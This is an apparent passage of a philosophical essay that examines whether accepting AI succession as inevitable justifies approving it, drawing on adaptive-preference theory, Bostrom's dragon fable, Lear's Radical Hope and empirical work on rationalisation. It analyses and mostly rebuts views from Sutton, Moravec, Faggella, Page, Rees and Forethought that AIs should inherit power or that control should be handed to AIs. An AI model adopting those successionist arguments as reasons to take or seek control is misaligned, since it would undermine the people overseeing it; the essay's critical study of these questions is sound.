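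Other critics of Elster deny that adaptation is a defect. Tore Sandven's two-part critique, *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), denies any basic conflict between adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve and being rational and autonomous. Sandven traces Elster's belief in such a conflict to a defective picture of human experience and rationality, and finds the same defects in rational choice theory, which explains behaviour as the efficient pursuit of given preferences. Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that when adaptive preferences are a problem, the reason is something other than their being adaptive. If these critics are right, showing that a successionist adapted is not enough to dismiss their view. The successionist could still be wrong, since a harmless process can lead to a false judgement.

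### Preferences for oneself and for others

Nussbaum and Sen worry that women in oppressive societies adapt to bad treatment, and that governments will then cite their contentment as a reason to change nothing. Breakey replies that many of these women have not changed their preferences. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage, who thought the abuse was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. On Breakey's reading, she still hated the abuse but had learned that her hatred of it did not count.

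Breakey contrasts this with a woman in an illiberal society who decides that she does not want a career. Given the obstacles, her decision may be wise, and other people should respect it. But if she concludes that careers are wrong for all women, including daughters who may grow up in a freer country, this is sour grapes. Her circumstances made it sensible for her not to want a career, but they are not evidence about whether careers are worth having. Breakey infers that adaptive preferences are good reasons for giving or refusing consent to what happens to oneself, but poor reasons for distributing opportunities to other people.

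Succession falls almost entirely on the wrong side of that line. An individual can consent to their own replacement, in a job or perhaps even in life, but anyone who endorses succession is judging what should happen to everybody, including people who have not adapted and children who have not had the chance to form a view. So on Breakey's own terms, the best defence of adaptation supports someone who has stopped grieving for H, but not someone who uses their own peace of mind to argue that humanity should give way.

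### From inevitability to approval

All the same, it is easy to slide from the one to the other. Set out in full, the reasoning might go like this:

1. Opposing an unavoidable outcome changes nothing.
2. Continuing to wish that things were otherwise is costly.
3. It is rational to drop attitudes that cost something and achieve nothing.
4. So it is rational to stop wishing otherwise.
5. So it is rational to judge the outcome good.

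Claim (2), about the burden of keeping the wish, is true of many people, though to varying degrees. Some people think the end of humanity would be terrible but hardly ever think about it. Others would find it harder to give up the wish than to keep it. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), a paper on what makes some of these preferences irrational, allows that a person may keep pursuing something infeasible because stopping would betray their most cherished values and their sense of who they are.

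The principle in (3) is too strong if it means that people ought to drop every useless and painful attitude. Grief is painful and brings nobody back, yet we would not think a bereaved parent more rational for feeling none. Philosophers disagree about when this kind of regret is justified. Thaddeus Metz thinks it depends on how easily things could have gone differently, so a person may regret not living to 150 if a modest change in the world would have allowed it. *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism* includes an argument that this is too restrictive, and that a person could reasonably regret not living much longer than that. Regret for H would be justified on either view. If humanity loses its future through decisions that a few companies and governments made within a few decades, it could very easily have kept that future.

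So (4) holds as a permission. If H really is impossible, a person can either stop wishing for it or go on wishing for it without being irrational.

The inference to (5) still fails. One reason is that a person can stop wishing for H without approving of S1. Most people think it would have been better if the First World War had never happened, but very few spend their days wishing it away. A person can likewise stop longing for H while still valuing it at +100 and S1 at −20. We can tell that they still judge H to be better if they would choose it as soon as somebody offered it.

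The benefits of holding a judgement do not show that it is true. *The Strike of the Demon* (Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) proposed the name "wrong kind of reason problem" for this issue. Suppose an evil demon threatens to torture you unless you desire something bad. You now have an excellent reason to get yourself to desire it, but the threat has not made it any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* describes one response, which is that the threat is only a reason to try to desire the thing, not a reason to desire it. The same entry compares Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God for the sake of the reward. The reward may be a reason to go to church in the hope of coming to believe, but it is not evidence that God exists. Similarly, the peace of mind that comes from believing AI succession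 is good is a reason to want that belief, but not evidence for it.

The step from (4) to (5) may tempt people because some philosophers define value in terms of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* sets out a theory that, in its simplest version, defines the good as what it is fitting to desire. If "fitting" meant "advisable", anything it was advisable to desire would be good, including whatever the demon chose. Defenders of the theory need to exclude that result, so they cannot accept the step either.

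An example from *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* shows the same mistake without demons. A car buyer ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because of a long daily commute, but the efficient car is unavailable. The buyer can sensibly buy the elegant one instead. But the commute is as long as before, so the buyer has no reason to start valuing the interior above efficiency. Likewise, someone who ranks H above S1 because people now alive would keep their lives, and their descendants would govern themselves, should ask whether any of that has changed. If it hasn't, the loss of H gives them reason to concentrate on the choice between S1 and S2, the future of unfeeling machines, but not to rank S1 above H.

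Calm has some value. If people faced S1 calmly instead of in terror, we might raise S1's value from −20 to −18, which is still far below H.

### When opposition still changes something

Claim (1), that opposing an unavoidable outcome changes nothing, is close to true by definition. But people call an outcome unavoidable when they mean something weaker.

People who call AI succession unavoidable often mean that it is very likely. Suppose that someone's efforts would raise the chance of H by one in a million, and that the difference between H and S1 is worth at least as much as the lives of the eight billion or so people now alive. Those efforts would then be worth at least 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a lot to weigh against one person's peace of mind. These figures are invented, and a real campaigner could not know their own effect so exactly. But when the stakes are this large, even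 a tiny chance of changing the outcome can be reason enough to act.

An outcome can also be unavoidable while its date and form remain open. If succession comes a century later, everyone now alive has time to live out their life. It could also still come as either S1 or S2, which are 80 points apart. Research that raises the chance that the successors will be conscious from 50 to 90 per cent improves the expected future by 32 points, from −60 to −28, whereas people who merely talk themselves into being 90 per cent sure only feel better.

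People can prevent some outcomes only by acting together. One engineer who resigns from an AI company will not stop succession, because somebody else will take the job. But the outcome might change if all the engineers resigned, or if governments agreed on a ban.

In the most awkward case, believing that an outcome is unavoidable helps to bring it about. Suppose a treaty against building superhuman AI will hold if at least 40 of 100 influential people support it. If all 100 think succession is inevitable, nobody supports the treaty and it fails. Each of them can truthfully say that their own support would have made no difference, since one supporter is far short of 40. But if 60 of them had thought the treaty could work and had backed it, it would have held. All 100 reason correctly from (1) about their own case, yet together they lose something they could have kept.

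### Accepting one's own death

People have long adjusted their wishes to death because it seems unavoidable. *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a dragon that demands ten thousand people a day to eat. After every attack fails, people give up and organise the deliveries. Orators explain that the dragon has its place in the natural order and that being eaten is part of being human. Centuries later, when the dragon is eating a hundred thousand people a day, a few scientists work out how to build a missile that could pierce its scales. The king's adviser on morality objects that the finitude of life is a blessing. The king agrees to the project only after a small boy cries out at a public hearing that the dragon is bad and that he wants his grandmother back. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king asks why they didn't start five or ten years earlier.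 At a hundred thousand people a day, a five-year delay means about 180 million deaths.

The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom accepts that counselling resignation "made sense" when nobody could do anything about ageing, but objects to the same advice now that research might slow or stop it. People in the fable had adapted so thoroughly that many could no longer see that the dragon was bad. Those who had merely stopped wishing for its death could start again once they heard about the missile, but those who had come to think it a blessing opposed the one project that could help until they were persuaded otherwise. Moving from resignation to approval therefore does harm when (1) stops being true, because people who think the outcome good have no motive to check whether it is still unavoidable.

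Søren Holm (2004), in *Slaying the dragon of the ages*, a letter responding to the fable, pointed out that longer life is not immortality. Unless medicine could make people indestructible, trains would still go up the mountain, though fewer of them. If Holm is right, (1) is false of death at eighty but true of eventual death, which people would still need to come to terms with. Believers in AI succession may be in a similar position if they think no species lasts for ever. That gives them reason to accept that humanity will end one day, but not that it will end this century.

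*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* raises a more general doubt about the fable. It argues that human beings cannot confidently judge an ageless life to be better or worse than their own, which casts doubt on both Bostrom's view and the view that mortality is a blessing. We may be similarly unable to judge a world of machine minds. But a person who cannot tell whether S1 would be good has no basis for endorsing it, even if it is inevitable.

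Many people resign or reconcile themselves to death without endorsing it. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* quotes the philosopher Linden, who thinks courage lies in accepting that death, if it is the end, is a "gruesome fact", rather than in pretending it is a blessing.

Succession differs from one's own death in ways that make acceptance harder to justify. Many people console themselves with the thought that their children, their country or their work will outlast them. S2 would remove that consolation entirely, and S1 would leave only what the machines chose to carry on. Unlike aging, succession would also result from what particular people do, and accepting it early makes their task easier.

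### The Crow after the buffalo

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear examines how a whole people, the Crow of the northern Great Plains, lost their way of life. The Crow had organised their lives around hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring tribes. A warrior won honour by "counting coups", for example by planting a stick in the ground before the enemy and defending it to the death. In the late nineteenth century the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved onto a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said of that time, "After this nothing happened." Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books (2007), explains that on Lear's reading, planting a stick no longer meant anything once hunting and war were gone, so the Crow could not even try and fail at the things they cared about.

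As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that the elders took to foretell the end of the buffalo. It also promised that the Crow might survive if they learned, as the chickadee does, by watching how others succeed and fail. Lear calls the attitude he finds here "radical hope", because those who have it hope for something good that they cannot yet describe. Taylor argues that this hope differs from wishful thinking because Plenty Coups saw his situation clearly. He worked with the United States government but never trusted it. The Crow sided with it, he said, "not because we loved the white man", but because they saw no other way to keep their land. He urged young Crow to go to university so that white people could not use knowledge to oppress the Crow, and he led delegations to Washington that helped keep large territories under Crow control.

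Plenty Coups therefore went as far as (4) and no further. He stopped resisting the end of the old life, which he could not prevent, but kept resisting the loss of the land, which he could. He found something to hope for in the new life without ever calling the change an improvement. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear describes him as a man who acknowledged the devastation and refused to despair. Lear also says that he does not know what Plenty Coups really meant, and that he set out to imagine what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was telling the truth. The book is therefore better support for the claim that such an attitude is possible and coherent than for any claim about what Plenty Coups himself thought.

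The Sioux leader Sitting Bull, unlike Plenty Coups, thought it dishonourable to cooperate. He supported the Ghost Dance, a religious movement whose followers danced to bring back the buffalo and remove the whites. Lear regards this as mistaking a wish for reality, and it ended with Sitting Bull's arrest and killing. Lear wants Americans to learn from Plenty Coups how to face the collapse of their own culture. Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole, reviewing *Radical Hope* in The Christian Century, distrust the comparison because, they say, this same culture destroyed the Crow. They call Lear's insights "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide".

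Their objection also applies to AI succession. The Crow could not have avoided the end of the buffalo, but the United States could have chosen a different policy from the one that drove them onto a reservation. A member of the public who expects AI to replace humanity may be in something like Plenty Coups's position, while an AI developer who recommends his example to the public is closer to the government's.

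The comparison also fails in an important way, because the Crow survived. More than a century later Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, organised an exhibition of Crow art at the Field Museum in Chicago after a year of struggle over how to present it. At the celebration a tribal leader told Sanders that she had counted coups that day. Lear took this as a revival of the old idea in a form Plenty Coups could never have imagined. Under S2 nobody would be left to revive anything, whereas under S1 the successors might revive human traditions if they thought of them as their own. That is about as much as radical hope could amount to for someone who expects such successors.

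### Conditions for reconciliation

Reconciliation leaves S1 ranked below H, so it does not depend on the faulty step to approval. It could be rational, but only if a person has good reason to think H is impossible for humanity as a whole, and not just beyond their own power to secure. That everyone else has given up is not a good enough reason. Breakey adds that people can adapt well only if their expectations are accurate and stable. Expectations about AI have seldom been stable for long. A person needs stronger reasons to stop defending H than to become calmer while still defending it, because if H turns out to have been possible, the calmer defender loses little, while giving up the defense may help to lose the whole 120 points between H and S1.

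The good they find in S1 has to be real. Raising S1 from −20 to +40 can be reasonable if they have looked at the evidence and concluded that the successors would have rich and happy lives, but if they raise it because −20 was unbearable, their reason is of the wrong kind, even though they never ranked S1 above H. They should be able to explain how their view changed and still hold it afterward.

They would also have to remain willing to take H back. People seem to adjust more easily to what they regard as permanent, so someone who keeps checking whether humanity still has a chance may never be entirely at peace. But in Bostrom's fable, the people who stopped checking were the last to hear about the missile. Reconciliation changes only one person's attitude, so it doesn't give that person the authority to give up H for anyone else.

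Someone who fears that humanity will lose its future can consider what would be worth valuing in S1 before H is gone. They can also work to make S1 more likely than S2 while doing what they can to keep H, just as a patient can make a will while continuing treatment.

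## What successionists argue, and how much rests on inevitability

When a successionist calls replacement by AI both inevitable and good, we can test whether the approval depends on inevitability by imagining that governments have agreed to ban superhuman AI and can enforce the ban. The approval is independent if the successionist's other claims still give a reason to prefer S1, the future of conscious successors, to H, the future in which humanity continues. Otherwise, it depended on inevitability. Sometimes the speaker turns out never to have preferred S1 to H, but only a good succession to a bad one, and other people mistook this conditional preference for approval.

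This counterfactual test is useful mainly because it brings H back into the comparison. Someone who thinks H is impossible has no need to mention it, so their reasons for liking S1 can seem complete. A traveller may have good reasons to like the only restaurant in a village, but if another opens, those reasons don't show that the old one is better.

The test applies only to an argument as written and doesn't show its author's motives. Someone who lost hope for H and went looking for comfort may have found an argument that never mentions inevitability, while someone who has had excellent reasons for years may say "inevitable" out of habit. People on both sides also have their motives questioned. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Richard Sutton told a conference that people fear AI too much and that some people who encourage this fear profit from it. He may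 be right about who benefits, but the people who are afraid could still have sound arguments.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec expected machines to become as complex as people within a century and eventually to surpass everything we know. He based his forecast on a curve of growing computing power and an estimate of the computing power of human biology, according to *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec by Dike Blair*. He expected the human race to be "swept away by the tide of cultural change", but insisted that this was not oblivion. In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec explained that he was less alarmed than many because he considered the machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form".

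This kinship does not depend on inevitability, because if the machines would resemble us in the ways that matter, they would do so whether or not we could have refused to build them. But someone can be less alarmed than other people by S1 and still prefer H. Kinship might raise the value they assign to S1 from −20 to +40 and leave H at +100, which would be reconciliation.

The word "children" also makes replacement seem more natural than it is. Parents leave the house to their children because they are going to die. If they could stay healthy forever, they would have no reason to die so their children could inherit it, and the family could look for a second house. Individuals certainly die, but whether humanity must make way for machines is disputed, and the metaphor makes this easy to overlook.

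Moravec also argued that people no longer fit the world they have made. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that technological change had stretched human adaptability to the limit, because our instincts suit life in tribal villages. In an interview reproduced by Elon University, he compared modern workers to animals forced to learn circus tricks. He thought going back would be a disaster because most of us would starve, so he proposed speeding up our own evolution by changing ourselves and building "robot children" who suit the new conditions.

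On one reading, Moravec's preference for robot children is conditional. He thinks a life that suits our instincts would be best, but he chooses from what is left because we could return to that life only through mass starvation. On another reading, he approves of robot children because beings who fit their world are better off than beings who don't. Either way, he compares robot children only with a return to the village. He leaves out the option of keeping modern technology and making it suit people better, such as by making a noisy factory quieter instead of replacing its workers with robots.

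### Sutton's step from inevitability to pride

In his interview with Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
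4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He gives no date, and he counts a takeover by technologically augmented humans as succession, so some of the futures he calls inevitable may be versions of H. Even if the most intelligent beings do gain power, others may still survive. The lack of agreement in (1) makes a ban on superhuman AI harder, but governments can agree on a ban without agreeing on how to run the world.

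Patel accepted all four claims without sharing Sutton's positive view of succession, so Sutton gave further reasons for it. One is that people have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and working out how intelligence works would be a triumph of that effort. Another is that AI would begin a new stage in the history of the universe. Stars formed from dust, planets formed around stars and life arose on planets. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AIs would be designed and could design other AIs. Sutton thinks we should be proud to bring this about.

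If succession were avoidable, people could still be proud of understanding intelligence, but H would give them the same grounds for pride, and they would be alive to enjoy it. Machines could also begin to design other machines while humans were still alive. A new stage need not be a good one either, since a nuclear war would also be a turning point in the planet's history. These reasons therefore pass the test, but they don't show that S1 is better than H.

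Sutton also said that he was open to change because he thought the present situation "pretty bad" and humanity's record not very good. This reason doesn't depend on inevitability either, but it does bear on the value of H. Patel replied that someone living under the tsar in the 1900s might reasonably have wanted change, but should have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. In the running example, a poor opinion of humanity could lower H from +100 to +10, which is still above S1 at −20.

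Another of Sutton's reasons combines a claim about control with a claim about morality. He said that we have limited control over the distant future, that we should not feel entitled to it just because we were here first, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that it go the way we want. The claim about control is a mild form of inevitability, so the test removes it. The moral claim remains, but it applies at least as much to someone who builds humanity's successors as to someone who doesn't want humanity to have any.

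Successionists' reliance on inevitability is clearest where Sutton discusses how to regard the machines. "It's our choice", he said, whether to celebrate them as our offspring or to be horrified by them, and he found it strange that such a strong feeling could be a choice. Sutton is openly recommending what Elster would call character planning. This is reasonable advice if people cannot prevent succession, but if they can, they first have to decide whether to build the successors, and choosing to feel proud of them does not help them decide.

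Late in the interview, Sutton added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called "a very important point". Sigal Samuel of Vox thinks most people would find the successionists' answers repugnant. People can accept something voluntarily only if they can refuse it, so succession cannot meet Sutton's condition if it will happen whatever they want. If Sutton takes this condition seriously, he has to hope that succession is avoidable.

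He had made a more plainly moral case in 2023, at a University of Toronto conference that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He argued that it is arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, but thought we might regard some AIs as citizens. He expected that humans and AIs could live together, as people with different goals already do.

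If enslaving such beings is wrong, it is wrong whether or not succession is inevitable. But this implies only that AIs should live freely beside us, which is compatible with H. To reach succession, we must also assume (4), that the most intelligent beings end up with the power. If (4) is true, people who had already built such machines would face a hard choice between keeping them in servitude and risking the loss of H, but people who had not yet built them could avoid both by not building any.

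Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage with Sutton, thought the danger was exaggerated because history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The moa, a giant flightless bird that people hunted to extinction in New Zealand, looks like a counterexample. Rifat also says the speakers agreed that technological progress often seems inevitable, but that unforeseen downturns have interrupted it, so individual decisions can matter. That is hard to reconcile with the certainty Sutton expressed to Patel two years later.

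### Faggella's worthy successor

In Koetsier's interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Daniel Faggella sorts opinions about AI by where people want to end up and how they want to get there. The "preservation" camp would forbid anything much beyond present humanity, the "progression" camp accepts enhancement and powerful AI as long as people remain at the centre, and the "ascension" camp hopes intelligence will go far beyond us. The routes range from strict control to no regulation, with international cooperation in between. Faggella puts himself in the ascension camp and favours cooperation, though he thinks it may make sense to stay with progression for a while.

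His argument for ascension extrapolates from the past. Life rose from "wiggling" amino acids through fish to human beings, and experience became much richer along the way. He says it could presumably become richer by as much again. He calls this ascension "the great moral good".

In a report that the Center for Genetics and Society carried, Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future path of life. None of this requires succession to be inevitable, and neither does Faggella's dispute with his friend Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who favours strict control of AI. As Faggella tells it, Yampolskiy thinks that posthuman experience, however rich, would not count at all because it would not be human. They disagree about value, so a guarantee that humanity could survive would not settle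 the dispute.

Faggella's argument also faces more direct objections. Even if experience has become richer in the past, it may not be able to go on doing so, and nobody has shown that it would do so in machines. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes a written definition in which the successor surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other traits, which is a large assumption. A machine could be very capable and good at surviving yet feel nothing, and a world of such machines is S2. Faggella himself does not think that the first powerful AI would automatically be worthy.

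In other passages he seems to be making the best of a bad situation. He told Koetsier that he would love to take part in whatever comes after us, but doubted a human mind would have much to offer, since we don't consult goldfinches about criminal law. At most, he hopes a superior intelligence will upload people into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware, where they might experience a trillion years of bliss, perhaps in six hours of ordinary time, before the intelligence finds a more productive use for the hardware. "If we must attenuate", he says, meaning fade out, he would like it to be delightful. He told Sutner that people would probably not have much control, but might arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

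Preferring a pleasant ending to an unpleasant one is not a reason to end, and if H were secure, humanity would have no need to bow out. Faggella's remarks could therefore mean that he endorses a worthy successor for its own sake, or that he expects humanity to disappear and wants the best version of that. He probably means both, since an outcome can seem both good and inevitable. But he also wants countries to coordinate to avoid an arms race, which would be pointless if people had no control over the outcome.

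### An essay about the end of work

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most sustained argument for inevitability discussed here, but their subject is the automation of jobs, not the replacement of humanity. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *Life after work* (2025), they predict that humans will become a tiny, wealthy elite with perhaps thousands of robots each. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous state benefits. This is a version of H, in which machines replace people as workers but not as the world's inhabitants.

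The case for inevitability begins with the claim that we discover technologies more than we choose them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for making aluminium. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated agriculture, currency and standing armies. Barnett and his co-authors admit that societies can restrain some technologies. Nuclear power was easy to restrain because it had substitutes, but many countries built nuclear weapons because those had none.

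Human cloning seems to be an exception, since people stopped it worldwide. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to bring a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. That may be right, but defenders of the thesis could say of any abandoned technology that its advantages were too small or too slow, which makes the thesis hard to refute. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay and regulation may be possible. Their examples are better evidence that useful technologies eventually get invented than that people can't influence when they arrive or how they are used.

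In a separate section, they argue that automation is desirable, addressing readers who accept that it is inevitable but would like to delay it. They think it would bring great material wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. These benefits would be just as good if automation were avoidable, so their approval of automation passes the test.

They do base their advice to hurry on inevitability. In their view, people can decide only between speeding up the change and leaving someone else to begin it. If full automation were avoidable, engineers could also choose to build tools that assist workers, an option they dismiss at the start of the essay. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago takes the message to be that if you can't beat them, you might as well join them, and replies that we can influence which technologies come first. His summary fits the essay's opening but leaves out the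 reasons they give for wanting full automation even if it could be avoided.

Someone could still use their argument to predict succession. If competition forces every country to automate, and if Sutton is right that power goes to the most intelligent, the human elite might not stay in charge of trillions of AI workers for long. This would be a reason to doubt the future Barnett and his co-authors hope for, but it wouldn't show that they secretly favour S1. Sutton might also object to that future on moral grounds. They describe the robots as "an army of tireless servants", and if the robots were the kind of beings he has in mind, that would be close to what he called slavery.

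### Arguments that do not need inevitability

Some people favour succession, or something close to it, because of what machine minds might be worth. The philosopher Henry Shevlin argues in an interview for Faggella's podcast The Trajectory that moral value may not be confined to humans or even to biology. One can accept this premise without wanting humanity to end. To argue for succession, one must add that the machines would be very numerous or have very good lives.

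Suppose S1's value of −20 in the running example consists of −100 for the loss of humanity and +80 for the AIs' lives. If there were three times as many AIs with equally good lives, they would contribute +240 and S1 would be worth +140, which is more than H. This result doesn't depend on how likely H is.

But H means only that humanity continues, so it can include happy machines too. Suppose humans keep 1 per cent of the available resources and the AIs use the rest. The AIs' lives would then be worth about +238 and humanity's survival +100, for a total of about +338. The value of digital minds is therefore a reason to create them, but it is a reason to replace people only if humans and AIs cannot share resources, or if keeping humans would require far more than 1 per cent of them. A successionist who relies on the number of machine minds may thus need a narrower claim about what is unavoidable: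 that coexistence will fail.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a similar division, in which current values might govern our own region of space while distant regions produce as much value as possible. The idea is part of its argument for handing control to AIs that pursue the good, which need not involve anyone's extinction. It argues that the future is likely to fall far short of what it could be by default, so a handoff only has to be better than that default. A critic can reply that people might instead improve on the default while keeping control.

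Forethought's argument does involve a different kind of inevitability, which concerns changes in values. One worry about a handoff is that the AIs' values would be alien to ours. Forethought replies that values will probably change a great deal over long periods anyway, so the change is not a drawback specific to a handoff. That reply would be much weaker if people could preserve the values they care about most.

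Arguments like this can appeal to people who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the right goals. If they built a machine that was wiser and kinder than any person, they might wonder why humans should stay in charge, or even continue to exist. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery says that if the risk from AI were higher, she would be very worried about how many people in the AI safety community would choose such a successor over our own descendants. She imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Panickssery considers this quite unlike apes evolving into humans, even if the llamas' world contains more happiness.

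Her example also bears on Larry Page's charge of speciesism. People who use that word usually mean that favouring a being just because of its species is like favouring a person because of their race. If an AI could suffer as we do, its suffering would matter as much as ours. But equal concern for humans and machines does not require us to prefer machines. The chimpanzees could give a llama's pain the same weight as their own and still object to being sterilised. A successionist must also claim that it does not matter who is alive as long as the total is higher, and many people who oppose speciesism reject that.

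The British cosmologist Martin Rees's approval of succession depends on whether the AIs are conscious. Faggella's interview *Martin Rees* includes the words "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" in its title. According to the summary, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing our species. He can hold this view without thinking succession is inevitable, but he needs to distinguish S1 from S2.

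That condition can require high confidence that the successors will be conscious. An endorser might value H at +100, S1 at +120 and S2 at −100. If the successors have a probability *p* of being conscious, the expected value of succession is 120*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 220*p* − 100. This exceeds the value of H only if *p* is greater than about 0.91, so at 90 per cent confidence the endorser should still choose to keep humanity. Someone who valued S1 much more highly would need less confidence, but anyone who accepts Rees's condition has a strong reason to investigate machine consciousness before stepping aside.

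Calling these arguments sour grapes does not answer them. If we learned that Page had despaired of humanity before he ever accused anyone of speciesism, we might trust his judgement less, but the claim that species is morally irrelevant would be no more or less plausible. A critic has to say which premise is false or what the argument leaves out, as Panickssery does.

### Sorting the statements

The same person can belong in more than one group, so it makes more sense to sort statements than people.

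| Statement | If succession were avoidable | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton: choose to see the machines as offspring and celebrate them | People would first have to decide whether to build them | Approval that depends on inevitability |
| Moravec: we cannot go back, so we should build robot children | Adapting technology to people becomes an alternative | Approval that depends on inevitability, or conditional preference |
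| Moravec: the machines are our progeny | The kinship remains, but does not put S1 above H | Independent, but perhaps only reconciliation |
| Sutton: humanity's record is poor | The criticism remains, but does not show that S1 is better | Independent approval |
| Faggella: ascension is the great moral good | The argument stands | Independent approval |
| Faggella: humanity should have a delightful way of bowing out | Nobody needs to bow out | Conditional preference |
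| Rees: we should step aside for conscious machines | The argument stands | Independent approval |
| Page: refusing to let digital minds take over is speciesist | The argument stands | Independent approval |

The table leaves out Barnett and his co-authors, who want humans to continue, and Forethought, whose argument concerns control. It also leaves out Sutton's objection to enslaving AIs, which supports coexistence unless it is combined with his claim about where power goes.

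Sutton's advice to celebrate the machines belongs with the abstract of his Los Angeles talk, which predicted succession and welcomed it without separating the two. Elster's account applies most directly to these passages. But Sutton has other reasons too, including his pride in science and his low opinion of human history. He could keep both if a treaty made H secure, though he would have to say whether they are enough to make him want the treaty to fail.

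## Experiments on whether people come to like what they expect

Elster argued mainly from fables, history and imagined cases. A correlation between liking and expecting isn't enough to show that people come to like what they expect. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, cite an average correlation of 0.51 between expecting a candidate to win the 1980 US presidential election and preferring that candidate. Some voters may have warmed to Ronald Reagan because they thought he would win, while others may have thought he would win because they liked him, which is wishful thinking. To separate the two effects, experimenters have to change what people expect and see whether what they like changes too.

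### An election and a tuition bill

In the week before the presidential election of November 2000, Kay and his colleagues approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and at Stanford University. Each person read a forecast from a supposed group of experts who had predicted the last four presidential elections to within one per cent. In one version Al Gore would beat George W. Bush by 51 per cent to 43, in another Bush would beat Gore by the same margin, and three more versions lay in between. The participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

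Republicans liked Bush less when he was forecast to lose (sour grapes) and liked Gore more when Gore was forecast to win (sweet lemon). Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush slightly more as his chances rose, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance. People who belonged to neither party showed no trend.

Kay and colleagues had expected this difference between partisans and other people. In 1991 two other psychologists had found no rationalisation among students who considered events such as higher ticket prices for sports matches, and Kay and colleagues suspected that the students didn't care enough about the events to rationalise them. In an earlier lottery experiment, people with poor chances of winning had played down a large prize but not a small one.

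The election forecast also showed what most voters wanted, so some participants may have followed the majority. But then unaffiliated voters would probably have followed it at least as readily as committed partisans, and they did not. Participants may also have wanted to look like good losers because they filled in the form in front of a researcher, and this explanation is harder to dismiss.

The second experiment avoided both problems. In an anonymous session, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. A very large increase seemed less bad to students who read that it was likely, and a very large decrease seemed less attractive to students who read that it was unlikely. Likelihood made no difference to how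 students judged small changes.

Kay and colleagues did not report standardised effect sizes, but their statistics allow a rough estimate. The test of whether likelihood mattered more for large changes than for small ones gave F = 5.82, with 2 and 191 degrees of freedom. Converting this to partial eta squared gives 2 × 5.82 / (2 × 5.82 + 191), or about 0.06, so the effect accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings not explained by the rest of the design. This is a moderate effect, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from twelve groups of about 17 students each.

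The students may also have doubted the forecasts. When the researchers showed the same material to another 183 students, raising the stated chance from 20 to 80 per cent moved their average belief only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale. A forecast that people fully believed might have changed their ratings more.

Kay and colleagues did not find that a large fee increase looked worse to people as it became more probable. This contradicts a prediction that Elster himself made in 1992 with the economist George Loewenstein, that people savour likely good events and dread likely bad ones.

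Students rated a fee decrease above an increase at every level of likelihood, so the results did not show endorsement either. This resembles reconciliation in the running example, where S1 (conscious successors) gains value but stays below H (humanity continues).

### When there is still a chance of escape

Research on reactance suggests that people do not simply like things more as they become more likely. In a 1966 experiment by Jack Brehm and colleagues, participants rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people make the best of an absolute restriction, such as a ban that will certainly take effect, but resist one that might still fail.

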